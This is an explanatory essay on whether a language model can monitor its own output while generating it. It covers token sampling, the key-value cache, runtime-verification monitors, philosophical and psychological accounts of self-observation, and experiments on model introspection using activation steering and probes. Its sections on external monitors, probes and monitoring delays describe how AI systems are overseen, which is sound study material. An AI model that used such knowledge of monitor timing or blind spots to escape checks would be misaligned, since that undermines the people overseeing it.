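# Can a language model watch its own output as it writes, and what would such monitoring require?

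## What happens when a language model writes, and in what ways can it be watched?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. For the model to monitor itself, some part of this process would have to register how the writing is going as it happens, and what it registered would have to affect what comes next. This is more precisely called meta-monitoring, because it tracks the process that generates the text rather than the subject of the text. A model that writes a correct paragraph about tides has processed information about tides, but it may not have tracked how it was producing the paragraph.

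Research on this subject addresses two main questions. The first is whether present language models monitor their own output as they write it. The second is what a separate process running alongside the model would have to read, how quickly, and what it would have to return to help the model. Neither question is clear without some detail about the mechanics of generation.

### How the text comes about

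*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous ones. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word based on the text so far, called the context. For example, given the context "So long and thanks for", the model assigns 44% to "all", 33% to "the", 15% to "your" and 8% to "that". A program then picks one word at random in proportion to these probabilities, a step called sampling. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the context and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of 77%. Repeating these steps enough times produces an essay.

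The units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly match whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin show a 12-word German title that splits into 27 tokens. Numbers split irregularly. In *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, Krishnamurthy (2026) points out that "123" may be one token while "124" splits into two. This matters when trying to identify exactly where a wrong number entered a text.

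A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. The network first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads from a running vector at that token's position, called the residual stream, and adds its own result back in (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). The residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far, and what one layer adds stays there unless another layer removes it. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, 4,096 numbers in the residual stream at each position, and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens (*VASAE*, 2026).

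Within a layer, one part works on each position separately, and another part, attention, moves information between positions. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) describes how attention works. The layer computes three vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights, and adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. The sum therefore comes mostly from positions whose keys match the query well.

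A position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones, so a new token changes nothing that the network computed at older positions. The software can therefore keep their keys and values for reuse in a store called the key-value cache. At each step the network processes only the newest token, adds its keys and values to the cache at every layer, and compares its queries with the cached keys. Krishnamurthy describes generation as a system whose state is the cache and whose only input at each step is the token just sampled. A later forward pass thus has access to more than the words themselves. However, the cache does not include the probabilities from which earlier tokens were sampled, and how much else a model can recover from it is a separate question.

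At the top of the stack, the network converts the vector at the newest position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores become probabilities by the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ)

where z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. Krishnamurthy works with a toy vocabulary of three words to follow "The dog chased": "cat" with a score of 2.0, "ball" with 1.0 and "car" with 0.1. At a temperature of 1 the formula gives them about 66%, 24% and 10%. At 0.5 the figures are 86%, 12% and 2%, and as the temperature approaches zero the top-scoring token always wins.

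The forward pass ends with these probabilities. Ordinary software outside the network then draws a token from them, and the network receives that token only as input to the next pass. The loop runs until the software draws a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. The network's weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay the same throughout.

Krishnamurthy adds that once generation has begun, the user's prompt is just the first part of the sequence and has no special status. The model's own earlier words come back as input in the same way as the user's words. Chat systems insert markers to show who wrote which part, but the markers are also tokens.

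### Why an emitted token stays

A plain left-to-right language model can add tokens but can't remove them, so, as Diab (2026) puts it in *Reviser*, "a mistake can only be followed by more text". *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the method's main structural weakness, because an early mistake becomes part of the input to every later decision. Krishnamurthy argues on theoretical grounds that after a factual error, the continuation tends to be fluent and to build on the error, because later predictions depend on the altered text and nothing in the network pulls them strongly back towards the facts. A model can still write "or rather" and correct itself, but the mistake stays in the text before the correction.

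Many current systems write out their reasoning before they answer, and the user may never see it. *LLMs4All* (2025) describes one such format, used in OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, which has separate channels for reasoning, tool calls and the final output. The same loop produces all three. If the reasoning contains a wrong date and the answer contains the right one, a user who sees only the answer won't see the error, but the wrong date remains in the sequence the model continues from.

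An output buffer, in which the provider's software holds text back before displaying it, works in much the same way. For example, *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) describes a model trained to emit a reset marker when it has begun an unsafe reply, and then to start over. The software discards everything up to the marker before it delivers the reply, so the user sees only the second attempt. The discarded text stays in the model's context during that attempt, where it can help the model produce something safer.

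Some models can delete text they have written. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trains a model to emit a marker specifying how many preceding tokens to remove. *SequenceMatch* (2023) favors deleting from the end of the text because adding a token and removing the last few are the only edits that require no recomputation of what remains. Diab's Reviser is more flexible. It outputs cursor actions (insert, move, delete, stop) that a separate program carries out on a canvas. But the network reads only the history of its actions, so a word it typed and then deleted is still part of its input. Diffusion language models instead refine a whole sequence over many passes.

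A plain decoder, the left-to-right kind of model behind most present systems, has none of these abilities. When tokens disappear from its context mid-reply, outside software has removed them, usually through a rollback. The software deletes the most recent tokens and their cached keys and values, and generation restarts from the last remaining token.

### Four questions that separate the kinds of watching

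Engineers described ways of watching a running program well before language models existed. Runtime verification is the field that checks programs by analysing their actual executions. Within it, *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019) classifies monitors by what information they receive, where they sit relative to the system, when they operate, and whether they affect the system or only observe it. For a language model, this scheme comes down to four questions: what is read, who reads it, when it is read, and what the reader can change.

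Watching a model write can involve reading its text, probabilities or activations. Anyone who has the output can read the text. The probabilities show how likely each alternative was at each step, and reading them requires access to the sampling software. Reading the activations requires access to the network itself. These distinctions separate three kinds of watching that are often all called "monitoring".

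| Kind of watching | What is read | Who reads it | When | What the reader can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal monitoring | The model's own activations, and its earlier text as input | The generating model | During generation, or later if the model rereads its text | The probabilities of tokens still to come |
| External review | Text, probabilities or activations | A separate process or a person | During or after generation | Depends on its powers: nothing, the next token, recent tokens by rollback, or the release of the reply |
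| After-the-fact logging | Whatever the record contains | Anyone with access to the record | After the output is final | Nothing in that output; only what people do next |

External review of a finished draft can look like inspection of a log, since both involve reading completed text. They differ in the last column because a reviewer can still withhold the draft or send it back before its release, whereas a log describes something that has already gone out.

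Both a model's self-monitoring and a separate check can happen either as the model writes or afterwards. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) sketches a separate monitor that works live. It reads activations just before an AI agent uses a software tool, and maps them to a decision to allow, review or block the action. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers who delegate work to AI agents, describes developers who watch for signs of trouble in real time and also review the code afterwards.

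The model itself can review its output after writing it. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes an agent that receives a list of known kinds of failure and reviews its own recent trace against the list at set checkpoints, with a compulsory check before it submits its work. If the check finds a problem, the agent gets at most three attempts to repair it and must then report whatever is left.

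"Live" also covers a range of monitors, which *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) places on a spectrum from synchronous to asynchronous. At the synchronous end, the monitor has a great deal of control over the system but may make it much less efficient. At the asynchronous end, the system keeps running while the monitor works, so the monitor may detect problems late. This delay matters in practice for language models. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, warns that an agent can run into an unrecoverable failure before an asynchronous inspection finishes.

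Logs are convenient because much of the data already exists and nobody needs special tools to collect it, but Ahrendt and colleagues point out that the data may be limited and poorly structured. A live monitor can usually run on stored records too, but *From Model Checking to Runtime Verification and Back* (2018) notes that a tool built for complete records cannot always run live. It may need the end of the text before it can judge the beginning.

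### One wrong year, watched in each way

Suppose a model is writing a short biography of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, who was born in 1815. The first sentence is fine, but the second gives her year of birth as 1816. If the tokenizer splits the year into "181" and "6", the text is still correct after "181", and the token "6" introduces the error.

The forward pass at "181" produces the probabilities for the last digit. Perhaps "5" has 60% and "6" has 20%, and the draw lands on "6". *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* measures this departure as the difference in log-probability between the model's top choice and the token drawn, which here is ln(0.60/0.20), or about 1.1. If the model had learned the wrong year, 1816, "6" would have been the top choice and the difference would be zero. The measure detects departures from the model's top choice, which are departures from the truth only when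 that choice is right.

The first opportunity for internal monitoring is the pass at "181". The activations there could carry a sign that the last digit is uncertain, but not that "6" came up, because it has not been drawn yet. The next pass takes "6" as its input, and if the network holds the correct year in some usable form, a conflict could register then. By that point "6" has been written, and only the text after it can still change. The model could continue with "or rather 1815", or it could go on without correcting the year. Another opportunity might come several sentences later, at Lovelace's death in November 1852. She was 36, but a birth in December 1816 would make her 35. By then more of the biography may rest on the wrong year.

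An external process that reads the probabilities can act earlier than the model can. It could pause the sampler after "181", look up the date and rule out "6" before the draw. If it acts just after the draw, it only has to roll back one token. A process that reads only text can't detect the error until "6" appears, and in practice it may wait for the end of the sentence. If it runs asynchronously, the model may be in its fourth sentence by the time it reports the error, and rolling back to the year then discards two sentences that may have been fine. An output buffer can hide the repair from the user, but without one, a user who has been reading along has already read "1816".

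The model can also catch the same error after it has finished writing. If the user asks it to check the dates, it may reply that the year should be 1815. It can do this from the text alone, without using any record of the network's internal activity when it wrote the year. If the user instead pastes the biography into a fresh session, the weights are the same but the cache from the original writing is gone, and the check is external review by a copy of the model.

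Someone who reads the log the next day can check the biography against a reference work, find the wrong year and publish a correction, but the delivered text still contains the error. If the log also records the probabilities, they could see whether "5" was more probable than "6" when the sampler drew "6". If it contains only the text, they can't tell from it whether the wrong year came from an unlucky draw or from a wrong date learned in training.

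## What would count as a system watching itself?

To catch the wrong year in the Lovelace biography, the model would have to detect the mistake while it was still writing. Philosophers argued about whether a mind can observe itself in this way long before computers existed, and much of the dispute was about timing.

The French philosopher Auguste Comte held that a mind can't watch itself think. William James quotes his objection in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890): "The thinker cannot divide himself into two", with one part reasoning while the other watches. Comte saw no way for the observation to happen, because the same organ would have to be both observer and observed. He added that the method also fails in practice, since even a simple calculation leaves no attention for watching, and if the mind empties itself in order to watch, it finds nothing to observe.

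John Stuart Mill replied that people can study a mental act through memory, just after it happens. He thought most of our knowledge of our own thinking comes this way. He also argued that a person can attend to several things at once, though less well to each.

Comte's argument, if it works, rules out only the same organ doing the work and watching it at the same instant. A separate program that reads a language model's activations is a different organ, so the argument doesn't rule out real-time monitoring by such a program. The argument is also weaker against a neural network than against an undivided thinker, because later layers read what earlier ones added to the residual stream. One part of the network can therefore respond to another within a single pass. But no layer can read its own result before computing it, or the token the sampler will draw after the pass.

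If memory a moment later is good enough, as Mill replied, "real time" can mean soon enough to affect something still undecided, rather than at the same instant. For a language model, that moment is at least one token long, and the memory consists of the text so far and the key-value cache.

James thought Mill was right about practice, but he agreed with Comte that a feeling must already be past before anyone can name or judge it. Someone who says "I feel tired" is at that moment in the state of saying so, and naming the tiredness changes it considerably and briefly weakens it. A language model's written self-reports have the same limitation. If the model writes "I'm not sure about that date", it does so in later passes than the one that produced the date, and the remark becomes part of the input to everything that follows.

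### Monitoring and control

Psychologists who study how people judge their own memory distinguish between monitoring a mental process and using the results to control it. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide a cognitive system into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which contains a model of the object level, something like a running simulation. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, which updates the model. Control is the flow in the other direction, which can start, continue or stop an action. The relation is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta level. Two department heads who discuss their departments also exchange information, but neither is the other's meta level.

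Nelson and Narens's main example is a student preparing for an exam. The student judges how well she knows an item, compares this with the level she thinks the exam requires, and either keeps studying or moves on. The judgement controls her behaviour even when it is wrong. In one experiment they recount, students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it, but they then recalled only 49%.

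An early judgement can also be less accurate than a slightly later one. A student who has just read an item may think she has learned it because it is still in her short-term memory. Nelson and Narens mention preliminary results in which people predicted their later recall more accurately when they waited briefly before judging. Speed alone is therefore not enough for a monitor, since its earliest signal may reflect something other than what it is meant to measure.

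Monitoring can also exist without control. Nelson and Narens call such a mechanism "spylike" and compare it to a time traveller who isn't allowed to affect history. Suppose one activation rises whenever a date in the text conflicts with what the weights encode about Lovelace, as it does after "1816". If no later computation reads that activation, it has no effect on the tokens that follow. An engineer could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, and use it to stop the reply. This would be external review, because the engineer's software would exercise the control. So finding an error signal inside a model with a probe doesn't show whether the model uses that signal.

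The opposite case, control without monitoring, is common. For example, a length limit cuts off every reply after a fixed number of tokens without using any information about what the reply contains.

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested reporting and control separately on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They chose a direction in the model's activations and labelled sentences 0 or 1 according to where their activations fell along it. After seeing a series of labelled sentences, the model had to label a new one in the reporting task, and in one of the control tasks it had to write a sentence whose activations matched a given label. The models could do both to some extent, and did best when the direction had a clear meaning, such as the difference between moral and immoral behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B reported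 the labels much less accurately than an ideal observer could have, and the researchers conclude that models can monitor only part of their internal activity.

One reason for caution is that each label depends on the sentence the model is reading, so a model could learn some of the labels from what the sentences mean, without monitoring its activations. To tell these two possibilities apart, we need a definition of self-observation that includes how the model gets the information.

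### Where the chain of monitors can end

A monitor can make mistakes, so one could add a second monitor to check the first, and a third to check the second. Nelson and Narens allow for more than two levels but use only two.

The regress isn't a serious problem, because a monitor can work without something else monitoring it. A smoke alarm detects smoke whether or not anyone has tested it. Testing it occasionally with real smoke shows how accurate it is, without a second alarm permanently monitoring the first. Nelson and Narens take a similar approach to people's reports about their own minds, comparing themselves to an optics specialist who examines a telescope to learn what it shows correctly and how it distorts. A language model's monitor could be tested similarly by running it on many texts with known errors and counting the misses and false alarms.

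This kind of test needs facts that don't depend on another monitor's interpretation. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) points out that a probe's reading is already an interpretation, because researchers calibrate the probe on data, and some properties have no objective signal to calibrate it against. The paper proposes asking the model about internal events that the software can record exactly. For example, some models route each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and the software can record which expert ranked highest in a given layer. With 256 experts per layer, a blind guess is right once in 256 tries. If the model names the right expert far more often than that, researchers can confirm it from the record without another monitor.

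The checks can also follow one another in time, and the chain then ends when the system stops checking. On Mill's account, the same mind does the work at one moment and examines it the next, so checking the check is another step for the same system. An agent that gets at most three attempts to repair its work has such a stopping rule. The rule guarantees that the work gets finished, but the final check may still be wrong.

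### How speakers catch their own errors

Speech is the human activity most like token-by-token writing, because a spoken word cannot be taken back either. In the 1980s, the psycholinguist Willem Levelt developed an influential account in which people check their own speech with the same comprehension system they use to understand others. An outer loop lets speakers hear a word they have said and notice that it is wrong. An inner loop sends planned words to the comprehension system before the speaker says them. Timing is part of the evidence for the inner loop. Someone who wants to say "orange" but starts to say "yellow" sometimes stops after the first sound, too early to have heard the word and recognised the mistake.

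A language model reads its own tokens back as input, which closely parallels the outer loop. The model even has an advantage, because it receives the exact token and can't mishear it.

The inner loop has no such clear counterpart. A plain decoder doesn't hold back a finished phrase for inspection. Later layers can shift the next token's probabilities before the draw, so some correction within a pass is possible, but the network can't stop the sampler from drawing. It can only make some tokens more likely, including tokens such as "wait" that delay committing to what comes next. Hidden reasoning runs through the outer loop, since the model reads back tokens that the sampler has already drawn, though it may look like inner speech because the user doesn't see it. Activations may also contain traces of words the model is likely to produce later. These would supply something like a plan, but an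 inner loop in Levelt's sense also needs a check on that plan.

Nozari, Dell and Schwartz (2011) proposed that speakers can detect errors without listening to their inner or spoken speech. When a speaker selects a word, several candidates are active at once. Conflict between them is low when one is much more active than the others, and high when two are almost equally active. The speaker is more likely to pick the wrong word when conflict is high, so the amount of conflict can serve as a warning. Some general control mechanism still has to detect the warning, but it doesn't have to process what the words mean. A chain of monitors can therefore end here too, since the last one only has to respond to a quantity.

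Their evidence came from people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. How well these patients detected their own errors depended on how well their word production worked, and had no significant relation to how well they understood speech. This is hard to explain if people monitor their speech through comprehension.

A language model's next-token probabilities are a counterpart to the competing candidates. When "5" has 60% and "6" has 20% for the last digit of Lovelace's birth year, the candidates are in conflict, and software can measure that conflict without any information about Lovelace. But the final probabilities appear only after the last layer, where the sampling software reads them directly. The network could use the conflict only if an earlier layer carried a sign of it or a later pass recovered it.

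Conflict is also a less specific sign of error in open-ended text than in picture naming, where one word is usually correct. After "The dog chased", the toy model in the previous section gave "cat" a probability of 66% and "ball" 24%, and either makes a good sentence. Conflict also doesn't signal an error when the model has firmly learned the wrong birth year.

### The temperature test

Speech monitoring means noticing errors. Researchers also ask language models to describe their own internal states, and whether such a description counts as introspection depends heavily on how the term is defined. A useful test case is a model estimating its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens.

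Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, tried this with Gemini Pro 1.0, an older Google model. When they asked it to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. They then asked it to write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains, remarked on the unconventional imagery, and answered "HIGH". Both answers were correct, but they are only illustrations, and the researchers didn't measure the model's general accuracy.

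They count these answers as a minimal case of introspection. On their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process connects the state to the report. The answers qualify because the temperature affected the style of the sentence, the model reasoned about the style, and that reasoning led to the answer. They contrast these answers with what Gemini Pro 1.5 said when asked about its creative process in writing a poem about elephants. It claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. That claim most likely came from the many human descriptions of writing in its training data, so it doesn't meet the definition.

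In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) consider the definition too generous. They imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. If the person reads it and correctly reports a fever, a causal chain connects the body to the report, but nobody would call it introspection, because anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. The researchers therefore require a process that gives more reliable information about the system's internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less.

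They also tested the temperature example on four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They asked for factual, "crazy" or unspecified sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). Every model nearly always answered "HIGH" after writing a crazy sentence and "LOW" after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. In a second experiment, a model judging its own temperature did no better than other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence, and none of the methods beat random guessing.

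These results are strong evidence against temperature reports as a source of information. They are weaker evidence about which method is better, because we can't rank methods that all perform at chance. Temperature is also an unusual target, because the software applies it only after the network has computed its scores, so the network never receives the setting. A model's failure to report it is therefore little evidence about whether the model can report its activations.

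A model could in principle have an advantage even here. In the toy example, the unlikely word "car" has a probability of about 10% at a temperature of 1 and 2% at 0.5, so drawing it is evidence of the higher temperature. A model that could recover its earlier scores could use them to weigh the evidence in each token, while a person with only the text would have to guess how surprising each word had been. But an outsider with a copy of the weights could get the same scores by running the text through the network, using about as much computation. Whether the model's access is privileged therefore depends on what the outsider is allowed to have. Geiping suggests that one could limit the outsider's information instead of its computation, for example by withholding details of how the model was trained.

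### Stricter conditions, and a different one

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: it depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the causal influence doesn't pass through the model's sampled output.
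- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers the fact that it is in the state, before or while it writes the description.

Gemini's two correct answers about its temperature meet the first condition and arguably the second, though Song and colleagues' results show that the prompt can easily override the setting. The answers fail the third condition because the model inferred the temperature from its own sentence.

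The fourth condition addresses accurate reports that a model makes without first representing its own state. Suppose a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. The answer is accurate and has an internal cause, but the model may not have represented its own state before producing the word. Lindsey therefore asks the model whether it notices an unexpected thought, because answering "yes" requires a step beyond being pushed towards one word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed this kind of test about 20% of the time under favourable settings. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence and says that the experiments don't directly demonstrate a metacognitive representation.

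It may be very hard to demonstrate that a system is watching itself. Geiping describes a concern from Morris and Plunkett (2025) that a report can match a state because both have a common cause, without the report depending on the state. For example, the word "crazy" in a prompt can produce both a strange sentence and the answer "HIGH". Geiping requires that natural changes in the state change the report even when the visible text stays the same. He doesn't require any particular pathway inside the network, because he thinks it is as hard to determine whether one process truly observes another as it is to answer the original question about introspection. Researchers can test his requirement directly, and temperature fails it. Given identical text, the network computes identical scores at every temperature, so temperature can affect only the random draw of the answer.

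Kammerer and Frankish (2023), whose definition Comșa and Shanahan quote, are less concerned with how a system gets information about itself. They define introspection as a process by which a system represents its own current mental states in a way that makes the information usable for "online behavioural control". This control corresponds to the downward flow in Nelson and Narens's scheme. For example, a model might infer from its odd phrasing that its temperature is high, and then write the rest of a calculation in smaller steps. It would be using information about itself to change what it does next, even though it got that information by reading its own text. One could still dispute whether a sampling setting is a mental state, but Comșa and Shanahan avoid that question by referring to internal states.

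A system can therefore monitor its writing usefully without introspecting in the stricter sense. A model that rereads "1816" and adds "or rather 1815" has monitored its writing, but we can't tell from the correction whether it had access to the state that produced the mistake.

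## How much of its earlier computation can a model reach while it writes?

A language model keeps a persistent state between tokens, the key-value cache, though the network can read it only in certain directions. Without such a state, the model would have only its past text to go on, and internal monitoring could never be more than rereading. vgel, Vaněk and colleagues at Charles University in Prague call the idea that models have no persistent state between tokens a "common misconception".

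### Two routes through the network

At each position, the residual stream carries information up through the layers. Attention carries it from earlier positions to later ones by reading the cached keys and values. Information never moves down, so a layer can't read what a higher layer computed, at its own position or an earlier one. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, compares this to a computer program in which only some of the operations that run after a value is stored can read it.

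In a four-layer network that has processed "181" and is now processing "6", layer 1 computed its key and value at "181" from the token's starting vector, then added its result to the stream. Each later layer did the same, starting from the stream as the layer below had left it. At "6", attention in layer 3 uses only layer 3 keys and values, so it can reach what layers 1 and 2 computed at "181" but not what layers 3 and 4 then added there.

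| What the network computed at "181" | Lowest layer that can read it at a later position |
|---|---|
| The token's starting vector | Layer 1 |
| The result of layer 1 | Layer 2 |
| The result of layer 2 | Layer 3 |
| The result of layer 3 | Layer 4 |
| The result of layer 4 | None |

Suppose a sign that the last digit is uncertain first appears in the result of layer 3 at "181". Layer 4 can read it at "6", but no layers remain to work on it before the network computes the next token's probabilities. If the sign had appeared in the result of layer 1, three layers could have used it. Even an accurate signal may therefore be of little use to the model if it first appears in a late layer. Real models have more layers, but the same rule applies.

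The rule also limits how long a chain of computation can run without being written down. Each layer uses what it reads from an earlier position to compute its own result, which only the next layer up can read. After four such steps, the chain has reached the top of the network, however many tokens the text contains. It can continue only through a sampled token, which enters at the bottom.

### What the token carries

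The last layer's result reaches later passes only through the sampled token. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits. By comparison, the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers at each layer, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number, although they probably hold much less usable information.

A token normally carries less than 16.6 bits, because it would carry that much only if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely. When the toy model chose between "cat", "ball" and "car" with probabilities of 66%, 24% and 10%, the chosen token carried about 1.2 bits on average.

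The token also looks the same whether the network gave it a probability of 20% or 90%. A later pass might still recover some of this probability information from the cache, because the layers below the last may already have favoured some candidate tokens.

### Counting the routes

One argument that models can reach their earlier states rests on the number of routes between them. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, trace it to *How information flows through transformers*, a 2025 post on X by the pseudonymous writer Janus. (A transformer is the kind of network described here, built from layers with attention.) To get from one point in the network to another that is n layers higher and m positions later, information has to make n moves up and m moves across. It can make them in any order, so the number of routes is

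C(m+n, n) = (m+n)! / (m! n!)

For m = 3 and n = 2, this gives 5!/(3! 2!) = 10. In the four-layer network, this is the number of routes by which information in the layer 1 key and value at "181" can reach the attention in layer 3, three positions later. Attention in each of layers 1, 2 and 3 can move the information forward any number of positions, including none. The information can cover all three positions in one layer (three routes), two in one layer and one in another (six routes), or one in each layer (one route).

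The number of routes grows very quickly. Over 100 positions and 31 steps up, the most a 32-layer model allows, there are about 10³⁰. Janus concludes that it is wrong to say language models can't, in principle, introspect on their earlier internal states.

The argument shows that the architecture allows such access, but the number of routes is a poor guide to how much information gets through. All ten routes in the example begin with the same key and value and end in the same vector, so together they can't deliver more information than the starting point contained. A route also carries very little if the attention weights along it are close to zero, and those weights depend on what the network learned in training. The count would be the same for a network with random weights, which couldn't report anything. The count therefore can't show that trained models use this access to monitor themselves,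 and it has no bearing on whether they experience anything.

### Anyone with the weights can rebuild the cache

The cache contains keys and values that aren't in the text, but they add no information to it, because the network's computations are deterministic up to the random draw of the next token. The same tokens and weights produce the same keys and values, apart from small rounding differences. A provider can therefore delete the cache and recompute it, and vgel and colleagues point out that this makes no difference to the model when it generates the next token.

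Anyone with the text and the weights can compute the same cache, so the model has no private record of how it wrote the Lovelace biography. If a person had typed "1816" after the same opening words, the cache would be identical to the one produced when the sampler draws "6". The cache can show that "6" was an unlikely continuation, but it doesn't record whether the sampler or a person put it there.

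The model can, however, use its earlier states sooner and with less extra computation than an outsider who starts from the text. When it writes token 1,001 of the biography, the states from the first thousand tokens are already in memory, and it reads them as part of a pass it has to run anyway. The outsider would have to run the network over all thousand tokens and then interpret the resulting states. Under Song and colleagues' definition of introspection, this difference in computation could count as privileged access.

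### A test with a state that the text does not reveal

Because the text normally determines the cache, a correct self-report could always have come from the text. To test whether a model uses its cached states, researchers need a state that doesn't follow from the words. They can create one with activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to the network's activations. Lindsey used this method to test Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues adapted it so that the steering ended before the model answered.

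The researchers' main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 64 layers. For each of nine concepts, including cats, love, truth and programming, they compared the model's activations on prompts such as "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything", and extracted a vector from the difference. They added this vector at layers 21 to 42 while the network built the cache for a first exchange with fixed wording. They then stopped adding the vector, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and started its reply with "The answer is". They measured the probability that the next token would be "yes".

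The model wrote nothing while the steering was active, so it couldn't have noticed a strange choice of words. The steering stopped before the question came, so the vector could affect the answer only through the cache.

With only a plain description of the experiment in the prompt, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that gave Janus's argument about the two routes, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, and the probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. Adding meaningless filler of the same length to the description instead had only a minor effect, so the prompt's length doesn't explain the change.

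Other checks give more mixed support. Injection hardly changed the model's answers to factual questions with obvious answers, and random vectors of the same size produced almost no shift towards "yes". But injection shifted answers to questions the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, these answers shifted more than answers about injected thoughts. Part of the effect may therefore be a change in how the model answers when it is unsure.

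The researchers also gave the model a numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They read its answer from layer 62, two layers before the end. With the explanatory document, the answer carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17. The model put 99.7% of the probability on programming when that was the injected concept, and 95.6% on truth, but less than 1% on cats or bread. However, it leaned towards programming and truth whatever the injection was, giving them 43% and 32% of the probability when averaged over all nine injections, so their high scores are weaker evidence than they appear. The result for love is better evidence, since love got 39% when it was the right answer and about 5% on average.

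### Where the signal fades

To see where in the network these answers formed, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer directly into token probabilities. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, describes this as finding which token the network would produce if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

A difference between injected and normal runs appeared at around layer 48, well above the layers the researchers had steered. It was largest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection came close to 100%, and it dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. The researchers suggest three possible reasons for the drop but didn't test any of them. Training on human feedback may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, its training text may contain few such claims, or it may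 default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar.

A model can therefore carry a signal about its own state that hardly affects what it writes, much like Nelson and Narens's "spylike" monitor. The layer rule makes the problem worse, because later positions can read a result from layer 60 only at layer 61 or above. That leaves the network at most four layers to use the signal at its strongest.

The answers also depended heavily on the wording of the question. The researchers scored each prompt by averaging the model's accuracy with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%. With the accurate description and no document, the model scored 50.1%. When asked vaguely whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", it scored 68% without a document and 84% with the meaningless filler. When the prompt wrongly said that the researchers had retrained the weights, the model did about as well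 as with the accurate description, so it apparently couldn't tell which kind of intervention had taken place.

The explanatory document didn't help every model. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 88.6% with it, but Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger relative of the Llama model above, fell from 75.2% without the document to 37.9% with it. The main reason was that it now answered "yes" in 97% of cases without an injection. These figures imply that it said "yes" in only about 73% of cases with one. The document had made the model more likely to claim that it noticed something, but those claims were misleading because it made them more often when nothing had been injected.

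The experiment is still strong evidence of access. The text was the same with and without the injection, and the answers differed, so the models must have used information in the cache that wasn't in the text. It is weaker evidence of self-monitoring. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues say their results don't establish that the model monitors its own states, since a leftover trace of "love" could affect an answer without the model representing that anything had happened to it. An injected vector is also artificial, and an ordinary state, such as slight doubt about a date, might be much harder to detect.

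### Which internal states can be put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues studied states that arise without injection. They asked which internal representations a model can report and what else it uses them for. Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, refines the logit lens. It estimates how a small change in the residual stream at one layer affects the network's final result, at the same position or any later one:

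J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is t or a later position. The average is over many positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying a state by J(ℓ) and applying the network's usual final step gives a ranked list of the words that the state tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging helps identify what the model could generally say based on a state, rather than what it says in one context.

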